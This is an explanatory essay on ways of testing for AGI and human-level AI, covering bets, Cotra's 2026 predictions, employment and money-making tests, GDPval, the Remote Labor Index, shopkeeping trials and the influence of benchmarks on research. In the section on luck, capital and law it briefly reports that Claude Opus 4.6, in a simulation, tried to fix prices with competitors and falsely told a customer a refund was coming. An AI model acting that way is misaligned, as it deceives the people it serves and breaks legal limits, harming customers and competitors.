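
Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study trends in AI, made a similar offer in 2022 to people who expected AGI soon. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they bet at even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen before 1 January 2026:

- one or more models score above 80 per cent on every task in MMLU, the question set by Hendrycks that Metaculus also uses
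- a laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion at competitive cloud prices
- one or more models score above 90 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- one or more models solve more than 80 per cent of the competition-level problems in APPS with their first answers
- an AI wins a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest based on the International Mathematical Olympiad
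- a robot reliably washes dishes, takes them out of a dishwasher and stacks them in a cupboard, without breakages and at close to human speed
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They would lose the bet if any two of the events happened, so the slow ones gave them no protection. Even if each of the seven events had only a one-in-four chance of happening, and all were independent, the chance of losing would be about 56 per cent.

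Barnett later wrote on the Manifold page that they would very probably lose. He said he had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did and had not thought carefully about the milestones. Extending the existing trends would have shown him that they would lose unless progress slowed a great deal.

His concession looks right. OpenAI reported a score above 90 per cent on MATH in 2024. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 on the Olympiad problems, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records as a gold-medal standard. A bettor could still have disputed the second result, because the Grand Challenge proper requires proofs that a computer can check, and Deep Think wrote its solutions in ordinary language.

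### Ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published pairs of tasks in five areas. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance of doing the harder one. The list has no pass mark, so no single item can decide the outcome. In *Hurtling through 2026* she reviewed all ten tasks as of 13 August.

| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | Harder task (about 20%) |
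|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old: met | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player: not met |
| Organising | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests: unclear | Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests: not met |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film with at least two characters from a one-paragraph prompt: not yet met | Make a film of more than ten minutes that Cotra could not easily distinguish from a festival entry: not met |
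| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that sell on the games shop Steam: probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that Cotra rates alongside or above named favourites: not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: met | Write a paper, from scratch, that a top journal or conference could publish: ambiguous |

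If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should reach about five of her ten milestones by the end of December. By mid-August it had clearly reached two, and had probably or arguably reached three more. She concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected. Organising and video were roughly on schedule, but mathematics was well ahead. Several AI systems earned full marks at the July Olympiad, whereas none had solved the hardest problem the year before.

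Cotra warned against drawing large conclusions from this. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks such tasks are also easier for AI. The same bias probably affects every list in this section, because people can settle a bet or forecasting question only if they can describe its items precisely.

### Who decides

Metaculus will accept a "confident credible statement" from developers that their system meets the criteria. This saves a lot of testing, but developers have an interest in announcing AGI. If people dispute a claim on the easier question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. On the harder question, a similar committee can decide without waiting for a demonstration or a claim.

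Marcus and Brundage must agree on the judges, who may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. The judges' discretion matters most for the prizes, because they must form an opinion on whether work is "Pulitzer-caliber" rather than check whether it won. The rules do not cover what happens if Marcus and Brundage cannot agree on a panel.

Forecasters have found fault with most of the alternative ways to settle these questions. A trader on the Manifold market about weak AGI refused to rely on industry experts because he considered them biased. In Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a user objected to letting people score their own predictions, and distrusted polls because the voters had money on the result. He was also reluctant to let a language model decide, since one of the predictions was that language models would still make errors.

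Cotra delegated much of her scoring to two language models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, then made the final decisions herself. Their assessments sometimes differed. Fable's was that AI had probably organised a child's party somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that it probably had not. Fable at first marked the four-minute film as achieved, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

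A prediction's wording can change even when its judge is honest. In January, Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post compared the card-playing AI with a top player. In August, she described the opponent as a top player with 50 hours' practice, a more definite standard and probably an easier one to match. Her mathematics prediction was also ambiguous. She had been thinking mainly about the theorem, but several people told her that AI could not yet explain its research well enough to write the paper unaided.

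Readers spotted a similar problem in Marcus's 2022 list. One comment under his letter pointed out that a proof in ordinary language may not determine a unique formal version. This leaves it unclear whether an AI should pass if it produces a different but valid proof that fits the description.

### Whether one system must do everything

In 2022, Marcus did not say whether the same AI had to do three of his tasks. In June 2024 he said that it did, because three separate systems would obviously not be general. He accepted a looser rule with Brundage. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but a developer may adapt a system to each task, as a person might study films before writing a screenplay. The judges can decide how general the result is.

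Barnett and Besiroglu, by contrast, allowed an "ensemble of models" on their benchmark items, and different companies could meet different milestones, so their list measured the progress of the whole field. Metaculus's questions require a single system to combine the skills, which makes them a better test of generality. They may also take longer to resolve, since a company might have one model that converses well and another that controls robots, with no commercial reason to combine them.

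### Whether an untested ability counts

In the bet with Brundage, the judges are to ask whether AI could do each task with modest resources, even if nobody has tried it. Marcus and Brundage suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This standard resembles the definition of "feasible" in AI Impacts' surveys. It prevents Marcus from winning merely because no company wanted to build an AI that writes obituaries, but the judges may have to estimate what a system would have done.

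Metaculus's easier question requires a demonstration or a developer's statement, so it could stay open long after a system is able to pass. Montezuma's Revenge is the most likely cause of such a delay, because a laboratory has little to gain from spending money on a 1984 game, especially if it must also check its training data for SAT papers.

Cotra's two organising tasks suggest how to judge an ability that nobody has demonstrated. She could find no documented case of an AI organising a whole birthday party, but she thought it might be possible for anyone willing to spend more on the software than the party was worth. She was much surer that no AI could organise a wedding, because couples would pay for one that could, and she expected that she would have heard about the first wedding organised that way.

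## Tests that ask a machine to hold a job or make money

Cotra looked to paying customers for evidence of what AI could do. Nils Nilsson, Mustafa Suleyman and Andrew Ng went further and made paid work the test itself. Nobody is known to have run any of their three tests in full, but since 2025 several groups have built benchmarks and run small trials that cover parts of them.

### Nilsson's employment test

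Nilsson had been thinking about machines and work for two decades before he proposed his test. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) described a dispute over whether AI would cause unemployment or turn out to be much like earlier automation. In the 1990s he challenged researchers to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. It would have to do any task that the staff might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. In his history of AI, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) explains that such a robot would have to plan and learn because its builders could not foresee everything the staff would ask.

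Nilsson's employment test, published in AI Magazine in 2005, extends this idea from one office to the whole economy. Machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid to do, and their progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Nilsson gave 22 examples, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, computer programmer and marriage counsellor. They came from a list of more than 1,500, according to his lecture slides (Nilsson, 2008, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*). A machine that could do 300 jobs out of 1,500 would score 20 per cent.

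Together, the jobs require almost every human skill. At least nine of the 22 examples involve physical work, and the Foresight Institute points out that the housekeeping cleaner's job alone includes everything in the coffee test. This breadth answers a common complaint about the Turing test. Cohen (2005) reported in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, published in the same issue of the magazine, that critics found the test too concerned with language and too detached from the physical world.

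Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since people do all of those jobs. In the same article, he also changed the test to require only that a machine be capable of doing a job, whether or not an employer uses it, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

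Nilsson set no exam for any of the jobs. When Muehlhauser included the test in his 2013 list for MIRI, he suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. He conceded that this would be a little unfair, because probably no person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. Nilsson's test holds a machine to the standard of the whole workforce, which is much higher than that of any one worker.

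The AI researchers Pat Hayes and Ken Ford rejected human-level AI as a goal. They argued that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds and that there is no shortage of people. Nilsson answered that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it.

### Suleyman's million dollars

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed his "modern Turing test" in 2023, while running the start-up Inflection AI. The AI receives $100,000 and must make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), it has to invent a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and put the item on sale. Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* adds that it must negotiate contracts, arrange delivery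 and run a marketing campaign, all with minimal human oversight.

Most of these steps are not very difficult for someone who knows the trade. The test is hard because the AI has to pursue one goal for months, divide it into smaller ones and react when a supplier is late or nobody buys. Suleyman preferred this to a test of conversation because passing the Turing test doesn't show whether a chatbot can plan over long periods.

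He said the test measured what an AI can do rather than whether it is intelligent. He called an AI that could pass it "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI. Since most business is done on screens, he thought such a system could do much of what a company does, with a few managers to check its work.

The pass mark is ambiguous because "make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. An AI that spent $100,000 on goods, sold them at cost and repeated this ten times would have sales of $1 million and no profit. Fortune describes the test as turning $100,000 into $1 million, which suggests that the AI must end up with the money. Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years, a period that ended in June 2025, but there is still no public record of an AI doing so.

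### Ng's remote worker

Ng, a computer scientist, once led a Stanford project called STAIR, whose robot could unload a dishwasher and fetch a stapler from an office. Nilsson wrote that the project was working directly towards his own office challenge. Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", which doesn't require a robot, was published in a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026).

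1. The candidate, which is either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and the video-call program Zoom.
2. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. The judge might, for example, train the candidate as a call-centre operator.
3. The candidate does the work, such as answering calls, and receives feedback throughout.
4. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

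The training and feedback are the most original part, because the candidate has to learn on the job. An AI that forgot its training by the next day would fail, however much it already knew about call centres. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero in long-term memory storage for the same weakness.

Ng gave two reasons for testing machines on work rather than conversation. In the Loebner Prize contests, programs fooled judges by imitating typing errors, and developers now want AI to do useful work rather than deceive people. He also objected to benchmarks with fixed questions, because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. It is harder to prepare for a judge who can choose any work.

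Ng does not say how many judges or jobs the test needs. With only one judge, an excellent call-centre system that could do nothing else would pass if the judge happened to set call-centre work. To test generality, several judges would have to set different kinds of work for the same system. The test also covers only work that people can do from home, so an AI could pass it and still be unable to do the dishwasher's job on Nilsson's list.

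### OpenAI's test of office work

The benchmarks are more modest than the proposals, but people have run them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP, then chose the occupations with the highest total wages in each sector from those done mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task might require a spreadsheet, a slide presentation, a video or an engineering design, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours.

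For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation scored each model by comparing its work with a professional's, without labels to show which was which. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because the models had recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first round. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored about 39 per cent. It was more accurate than Claude but more likely to lose because of bad formatting.

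This does not mean that GPT-5 could do 39 per cent of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time an expert would save by letting the model try first, checking the result and redoing the task if it was not good enough. On average the expert needs 404 minutes for a task and 109 minutes to check the model's attempt, and GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes. The expected time is therefore

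4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the expert before anyone checks its work. An expert who uses it and has to check and correct its work finishes only 1.12 times as fast as one working without it. The older GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of the time, would have slowed the expert down. By the same calculation, a model saves time only if its work is acceptable in more than about 27 per cent of cases.

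The calculation also leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes. When experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3 per cent of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

Later scores were much higher. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI produced these figures on its own benchmark, but a competitor's model scored highest in the first round, which is some reason to trust the method.

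### The Remote Labor Index

A test based on freelance work gave a very different result in the same month as the GDPval paper. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The team came from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, and included Hendrycks. The projects span fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and product design. Each has a written brief, the files needed and the freelancer's finished product. Together, the projects took people more than 6,000 hours and cost nearly $144,000.

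Three evaluators compared each piece of AI work with the freelancer's. The AI's work counted as a success if most of them thought it was at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed about 94 per cent of the time.

The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects and would have earned $1,720. The failures were often obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes, and others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 36 per cent of the deliverables were incomplete, and about 18 per cent had corrupt or unusable files. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Scores had risen only slightly by early 2026, when the best published result was still below 5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of autumn 2026 came out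 after that, so the old scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Why the two results differed so much

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 220 graded tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation, not told which work is human | Trained evaluators and specialists, with the freelancer's work as a reference |
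| Best first score | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5's first score | 39% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 took both tests, so the choice of models does not explain the gap, which is probably due mostly to the kind of work. Most office occupations produce documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models. Freelance clients often buy animations, three-dimensional models and playable games, where an AI has to look at or listen to its work to find the mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues say that many failures came from being unable to check and correct work in this way. Formatting errors that GPT-5 could have seen by opening its files were also a major cause of its losses on GDPval, and a prompt that made it inspect the files raised its win rate by five percentage points.

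The projects are also longer, and a client will not pay for a film with a good script and a missing ending. Suppose a project has five parts and an AI has a 48 per cent chance of doing each one acceptably. If the chances are independent, it completes the whole project

0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 per cent of the time.

The exact match with Manus's score is a coincidence, since nobody divided the projects in this way. But the example shows that both results could be accurate even if an AI did the parts of both kinds of work equally well. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GDPval measures how much AI could help workers, while their index measures how much it could do alone. The cost calculation for GPT-5 supports this reading of GDPval, because an expert has to check every piece of work.

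Neither benchmark tests a whole remote job. Both leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. GDPval also states each task completely at the start, whereas Ng's call-centre operator would have to deal with incomplete information all day. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5 had to work out where the data was and what format to use, and its results got worse.

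### Running a shop

Shopkeeping trials come closest to Suleyman's test, but they involve much smaller sums. In February 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in fees. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. The score is the value of the model's cash and unsold goods at the end, so the test needs no graders.

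Each model had five attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Even the best models failed badly in some runs, often after they misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. In one, Claude decided that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 charge to the FBI as a crime. A second version, released that November, simulates a full year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had finished it with about $8,000.

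In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small self-service one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month in spring 2025. People physically stocked it. The shop lost money. Claude found unusual products when customers asked for them, but it gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

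Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better record-keeping and another AI as manager. The shop had expanded to other cities and was mostly profitable, but the AI running it was still easy to mislead. Around the same time, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded a version in their newsroom to give away its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000.

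These trials reveal weaknesses that a single office task would not. For example, a shop can go bankrupt by giving every customer a generous discount, even though one such discount would do little harm.

### Luck, capital and law

Profit is easy to measure but depends on much besides ability. Hackaday joked that most people would fail Suleyman's test, and that a simple script that picked mutual funds could pass it given enough time. Suleyman's deadline of a few months rules out the script. The test also doesn't require that most people could pass it, since he wanted to know what an AI can do in the world, not whether it matches an ordinary person.

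Luck is a more serious problem. Imagine a gambler with $100,000 who makes fair bets until the money is gone or reaches $1 million. Fair bets leave the expected amount unchanged, so the chance of success, *p*, satisfies

*p* × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

which gives 10 per cent. If ten programs gambled like this independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and its owners could then announce that it had passed. Retail is not a casino, but staking everything on one fashionable product is not very different. The remedy is to fix the number of attempts beforehand and publish all of them, as Andon Labs did with its five runs.

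Money and reputation can affect the result too. A well-known AI company could sell a dull product to people who were just curious about it, or get better terms from suppliers than an unknown shopkeeper would. A fair comparison would give human entrepreneurs the same budget, deadline and publicity.

An AI may fail the test because of legal rules rather than a lack of skill, since it cannot own a company or sign a contract in its own name and needs a person to do it. It may also make money by breaking rules. In one simulation by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to fix prices with its competitors, and it told a customer that a refund was coming but never sent it. In Project Vend, the AIs favored a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until somebody told them about a 1958 law against trading in onion futures. A usable version of the test would have to subtract illegal profits,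 so somebody would have to examine how the AI made its money.

### Whether a job is the sum of its tasks

A benchmark divides work into tasks, and a machine might do every task without being able to do the job. A receptionist also notices that a visitor is upset, and a paralegal knows which lawyer needs to hear about a problem today. Tests designed for people often leave out such abilities, as Davis noticed with school examinations, and OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* gives a similar warning about vocational tests. This is a weakness of Muehlhauser's proposed vocational exams and, to a lesser extent, of GDPval.

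It counts much less against the original proposals, because Nilsson asked for whole jobs and the candidate in Ng's test works for several days under someone who can change the instructions.

Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that machines that take over some tasks can raise the value of the tasks only workers can do. If software drafts contracts in minutes, a lawyer who can judge which contract a client needs may become more useful. A machine could therefore do half the tasks in an occupation without reducing employment in it.

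The American figures fit this so far. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research*, nearly all legal jobs are in the quarter of employment most exposed to AI, yet official projections show employment growing in all four exposure groups between 2024 and 2034. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that exposure does not imply job loss or even a probability of automation. Hiring of people in their early twenties has slowed in the occupations where AI automates the most work, though other economic changes may explain some of the slowdown.

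The employment test may still be a good measure of ability, but a high score would not be a forecast of unemployment. If machines could do every job more cheaply than people, though, no tasks would be left that only workers could do, and Autor's argument would no longer be very reassuring.

### Whether the warning would come too late

Suleyman wanted his test to warn people that AI had entered a new phase, but the warning may come late. An AI that can build a million-dollar business in a few months can already compete with real businesses, and its owners may be using it for that before anyone organises a test. The employment test has the same problem at its upper end, because by the time machines can do 90 per cent of jobs, people will know without a test that something has changed.

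Nilsson's two refinements are a partial answer. He measured the fraction of jobs machines could do, so the score could start to rise long before they could do every job. He also counted jobs that machines were able to do, whether or not employers had bought the machines. Patwardhan and colleagues make a similar argument for GDPval. They point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so a direct test of ability can show progress before statistics on adoption and growth do.

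The fraction of jobs a machine can do may still be a poor early warning, for the reason Goertzel and Wigmore gave about partial progress. A system that could not remember last week's instructions might fail nearly every job, so the score could stay close to zero and then jump. Measures of smaller improvements help. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also judge which of two failed attempts came closer to what the client wanted, and by that measure newer models were generally improving even though almost none of their work was acceptable.

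Early measures can err the other way and raise false alarms. Anthropic (2026) cites a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. Ten years later, most of those jobs were still growing healthily. Anthropic's own study found limited evidence that AI had affected employment by March 2026, five months after Claude came close to matching professionals on GDPval.

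Ng's test is less open to the criticism that it comes too late, because he wanted it mainly to correct premature claims of AGI. He worried that students were avoiding whole fields of study, and executives were choosing projects, because they assumed AGI was about to arrive. He wrote that it would be good if every system failed his test, because that would reduce the risk of an investment bubble.

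## What is known about the influence of such lists

If Ng is right that claims about AGI affect the choices of students and companies, the lists people use to define AGI may matter well outside research, but the evidence for this is uneven. Researchers have used interviews and large collections of papers to study how benchmarks direct scientific work. Forecasters have kept good records of their predictions, but fewer of what persuaded them. Evidence on the public is scarce, and very little of the evidence on any of these groups concerns informal lists.

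### Where researchers put their effort

AI researchers rely heavily on a few benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tracked the datasets that machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020 (43,140 papers, according to Koch, 2023) and found that use was increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. According to *DataFinder* (2023), in every field more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving around a German city. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the top 10 per cent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90 per cent. In computer vision, the top 5 per cent appeared in as many papers as the other 95 per cent.

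These counts show that researchers use the same tests, but not that the tests drew them to the problems. People who already worked on recognising images would naturally choose a well-known collection of images.

Better evidence comes from the history of AI. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how chess affected AI research in the 1960s. Researchers concentrated on searching deep trees of possible moves, because that improved a program's play, and neglected other problems and methods. In the 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA and IBM promoted a more organised kind of contest for speech recognition and translation. Competitors received the same training data and submitted their programs to a referee for scoring. Researchers who had once produced results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

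Sponsors have also used contests to attract researchers to a subject. An American government institute spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Netflix ran a prize from 2006 to 2009 to improve its film recommendations. Both sponsors clearly expected to influence research, but measuring how far they succeeded would require comparing these subjects with similar ones that had no contest.

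The best-documented case is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes this result as the widely acknowledged start of the field's move to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Within a year, leading researchers had founded a conference devoted to deep learning.

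In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews and computational analysis to argue that benchmarking created the conditions for AI research to become a monoculture, a field in which almost everyone pursues the same approach. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises part of their reasoning. Several established methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Deep learning suited the benchmarks better because its developers could reliably raise their scores by building larger systems. If a scientist needs a record score to publish in a prestigious venue, improving a method that already works is safer than trying a new one. The University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning* reports Koch's view that the field's shift from peer review to benchmarking was pivotal.

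ImageNet's influence on the field is well documented, but its share of the credit for deep learning's revival in the 2010s is uncertain because other things changed at the same time. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites Sara Hooker's argument that the revival happened because chips suited to parallel processing had become widely available. Better chips would have helped neural networks even without a contest.

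### The objection to "general" benchmarks

Raji and colleagues think that people treat benchmarks of general ability as complete, even though somebody has to choose a limited set of items. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in the children's book that gave their paper its title. In the book, Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

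Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them to eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licences and whether models still had room to improve. Grace collected tasks for AI Impacts in a similar way, though she did not claim that hers measured general understanding. Raji and colleagues point out that GLUE does not test whether models handle negation properly, which any theory of language understanding would include.

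They also describe the effects of taking such scores too seriously. In 2012 the researcher Kiri Wagstaff complained that many of her colleagues had competed to classify irises and mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. In 2021 Microsoft called a model's result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, an important milestone toward general AI. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing, which is good evidence that the score had commercial value regardless of what it measured.

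Raji and colleagues' paper is strongest on whether the tests measure what people say they measure, and weaker on the damage to research, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have done without the benchmarks. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for specific practical tasks and study general abilities in other ways, such as by analysing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

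Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend the objection from benchmarks to AGI itself. They describe six problems, including the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks scientific or social merit. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. They also doubt that ARC will broaden research as its makers hope, because it has become another contest for high scores and the press encourages the competitors. OpenAI's choice of its most flattering ARC-AGI-3 result in September 2026 is consistent with this concern.

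They propose pursuing many specific goals instead. They concede that they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would avoid these problems, but they think the word has so much cultural significance that even a careful definition would encourage exaggeration. This is a reasonable prediction, though they have not measured how many researchers choose projects because of the word.

More benchmarks would not necessarily help. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how a single dominant benchmark favours methods that happen to suit its peculiarities, while having several lets researchers report the ones that make their models look best. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should matter more than scores, adds that even small random variations can exceed the improvements researchers announce. Some effort therefore goes into pursuing differences that are not real.

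### The defence of shared targets

Defenders of benchmarks also cite ImageNet. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning once carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after striking results on a test everyone understood. He thinks that without such tests the change might have taken many more years or never happened. If he is right, a benchmark helped end the earlier neglect of deep learning, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give as an example of a goal lottery.

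The two accounts are compatible. A public score can help persuade sceptics that an unpopular method works, and once that method is accepted, the same score can make it harder for the next unpopular method to get attention.

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* defends the record of benchmarks but admits that their success is puzzling. Statisticians advise restricting access to test data, since people who can check their scores repeatedly will fit their methods to the test. Machine learning researchers put the data on the internet, but the benchmarks still worked. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also describes benchmarks as central to the recent progress in deep learning. Even Koch, a critic, acknowledges that AI's success is a compelling challenge to the belief that science needs exploratory research to advance.

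There is fairly good evidence that shared targets speed progress towards them. It is much harder to establish whether they speed progress overall, since that depends on the value of the work researchers gave up.

### Whether informal lists have the same effect

A proposed test probably has the most influence after somebody turns it into a benchmark, because a benchmark gives researchers data to work with and a number to publish, which an informal list does not. Few teams entered the 2016 Winograd schema contest, but SuperGLUE later included the schemas as a task, and large numbers of researchers worked on them without caring about the original prize. ARC, which had puzzles and a scoring rule from the start, soon drew hundreds of teams.

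No comparable record of influence exists for the coffee test, the robot college student or Nilsson's employment test. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to build household robots, apart from any test. Figure may have chosen coffee for its 2024 demonstration partly because the test was famous, but making coffee is also a familiar chore.

In an article on six things that AI could not yet do, Digital Trends (2018) claimed that much of the progress in AI had been a response to statements that a computer would never do something. The article gives no example of a project that began this way. Sociologists who study expectations make a similar, testable claim that public promises about a technology help to bring it about by attracting money and staff. If that is true of lists, work on the listed tasks should grow faster after publication than work on similar unlisted tasks. The AI Impacts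 list would suit a test of this because it has a fixed date and 32 precisely worded items. It is unclear whether anyone has done one. The Angry Birds task is still unmet after ten years on the list, which is weak evidence against a strong effect.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

Lists affect forecasts partly through how the question is defined. A Metaculus date depends heavily on whichever item takes longest to achieve, and AI Impacts gets very different dates when it asks about tasks than when it asks about occupations. Whether a list also changes what people believe about AI is a separate question. One way to study it is to check whether forecasters who predict benchmark scores accurately also predict events in the wider world accurately.

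Around the start of 2025, the project AI Digest asked people to predict both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far more confident of rapid progress than most researchers.

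| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is the human baseline | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
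| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the group's forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks but mixed on real-world effects. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the level forecast.

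The contrast is real, but some details weaken it. The starting value for FrontierMath rose from 2 to 24 per cent when OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of 413 forecasters answered after that, so most of them had a much smaller rise to predict. On Cybench, the group foresaw 27 of the 47 points that the best score gained, or 57 per cent. It foresaw 44 per cent of the growth in revenue, which is somewhat worse. Revenue forecasts also have more room for error, because revenue has no upper limit, while a test score cannot exceed 100 per cent.

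An outdated figure caused part of the error. The $4.7 billion in the survey was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December the true total for the three companies was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies growth of 16 / 4.7, or about 3.4 times. Applied to the right starting figure, that would have given

3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $21.8 billion,

which removes about 40 per cent of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by about 4.8 times in a year.

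The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between each probability and what happened, counting an event that occurred as 1, and take the average:

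(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

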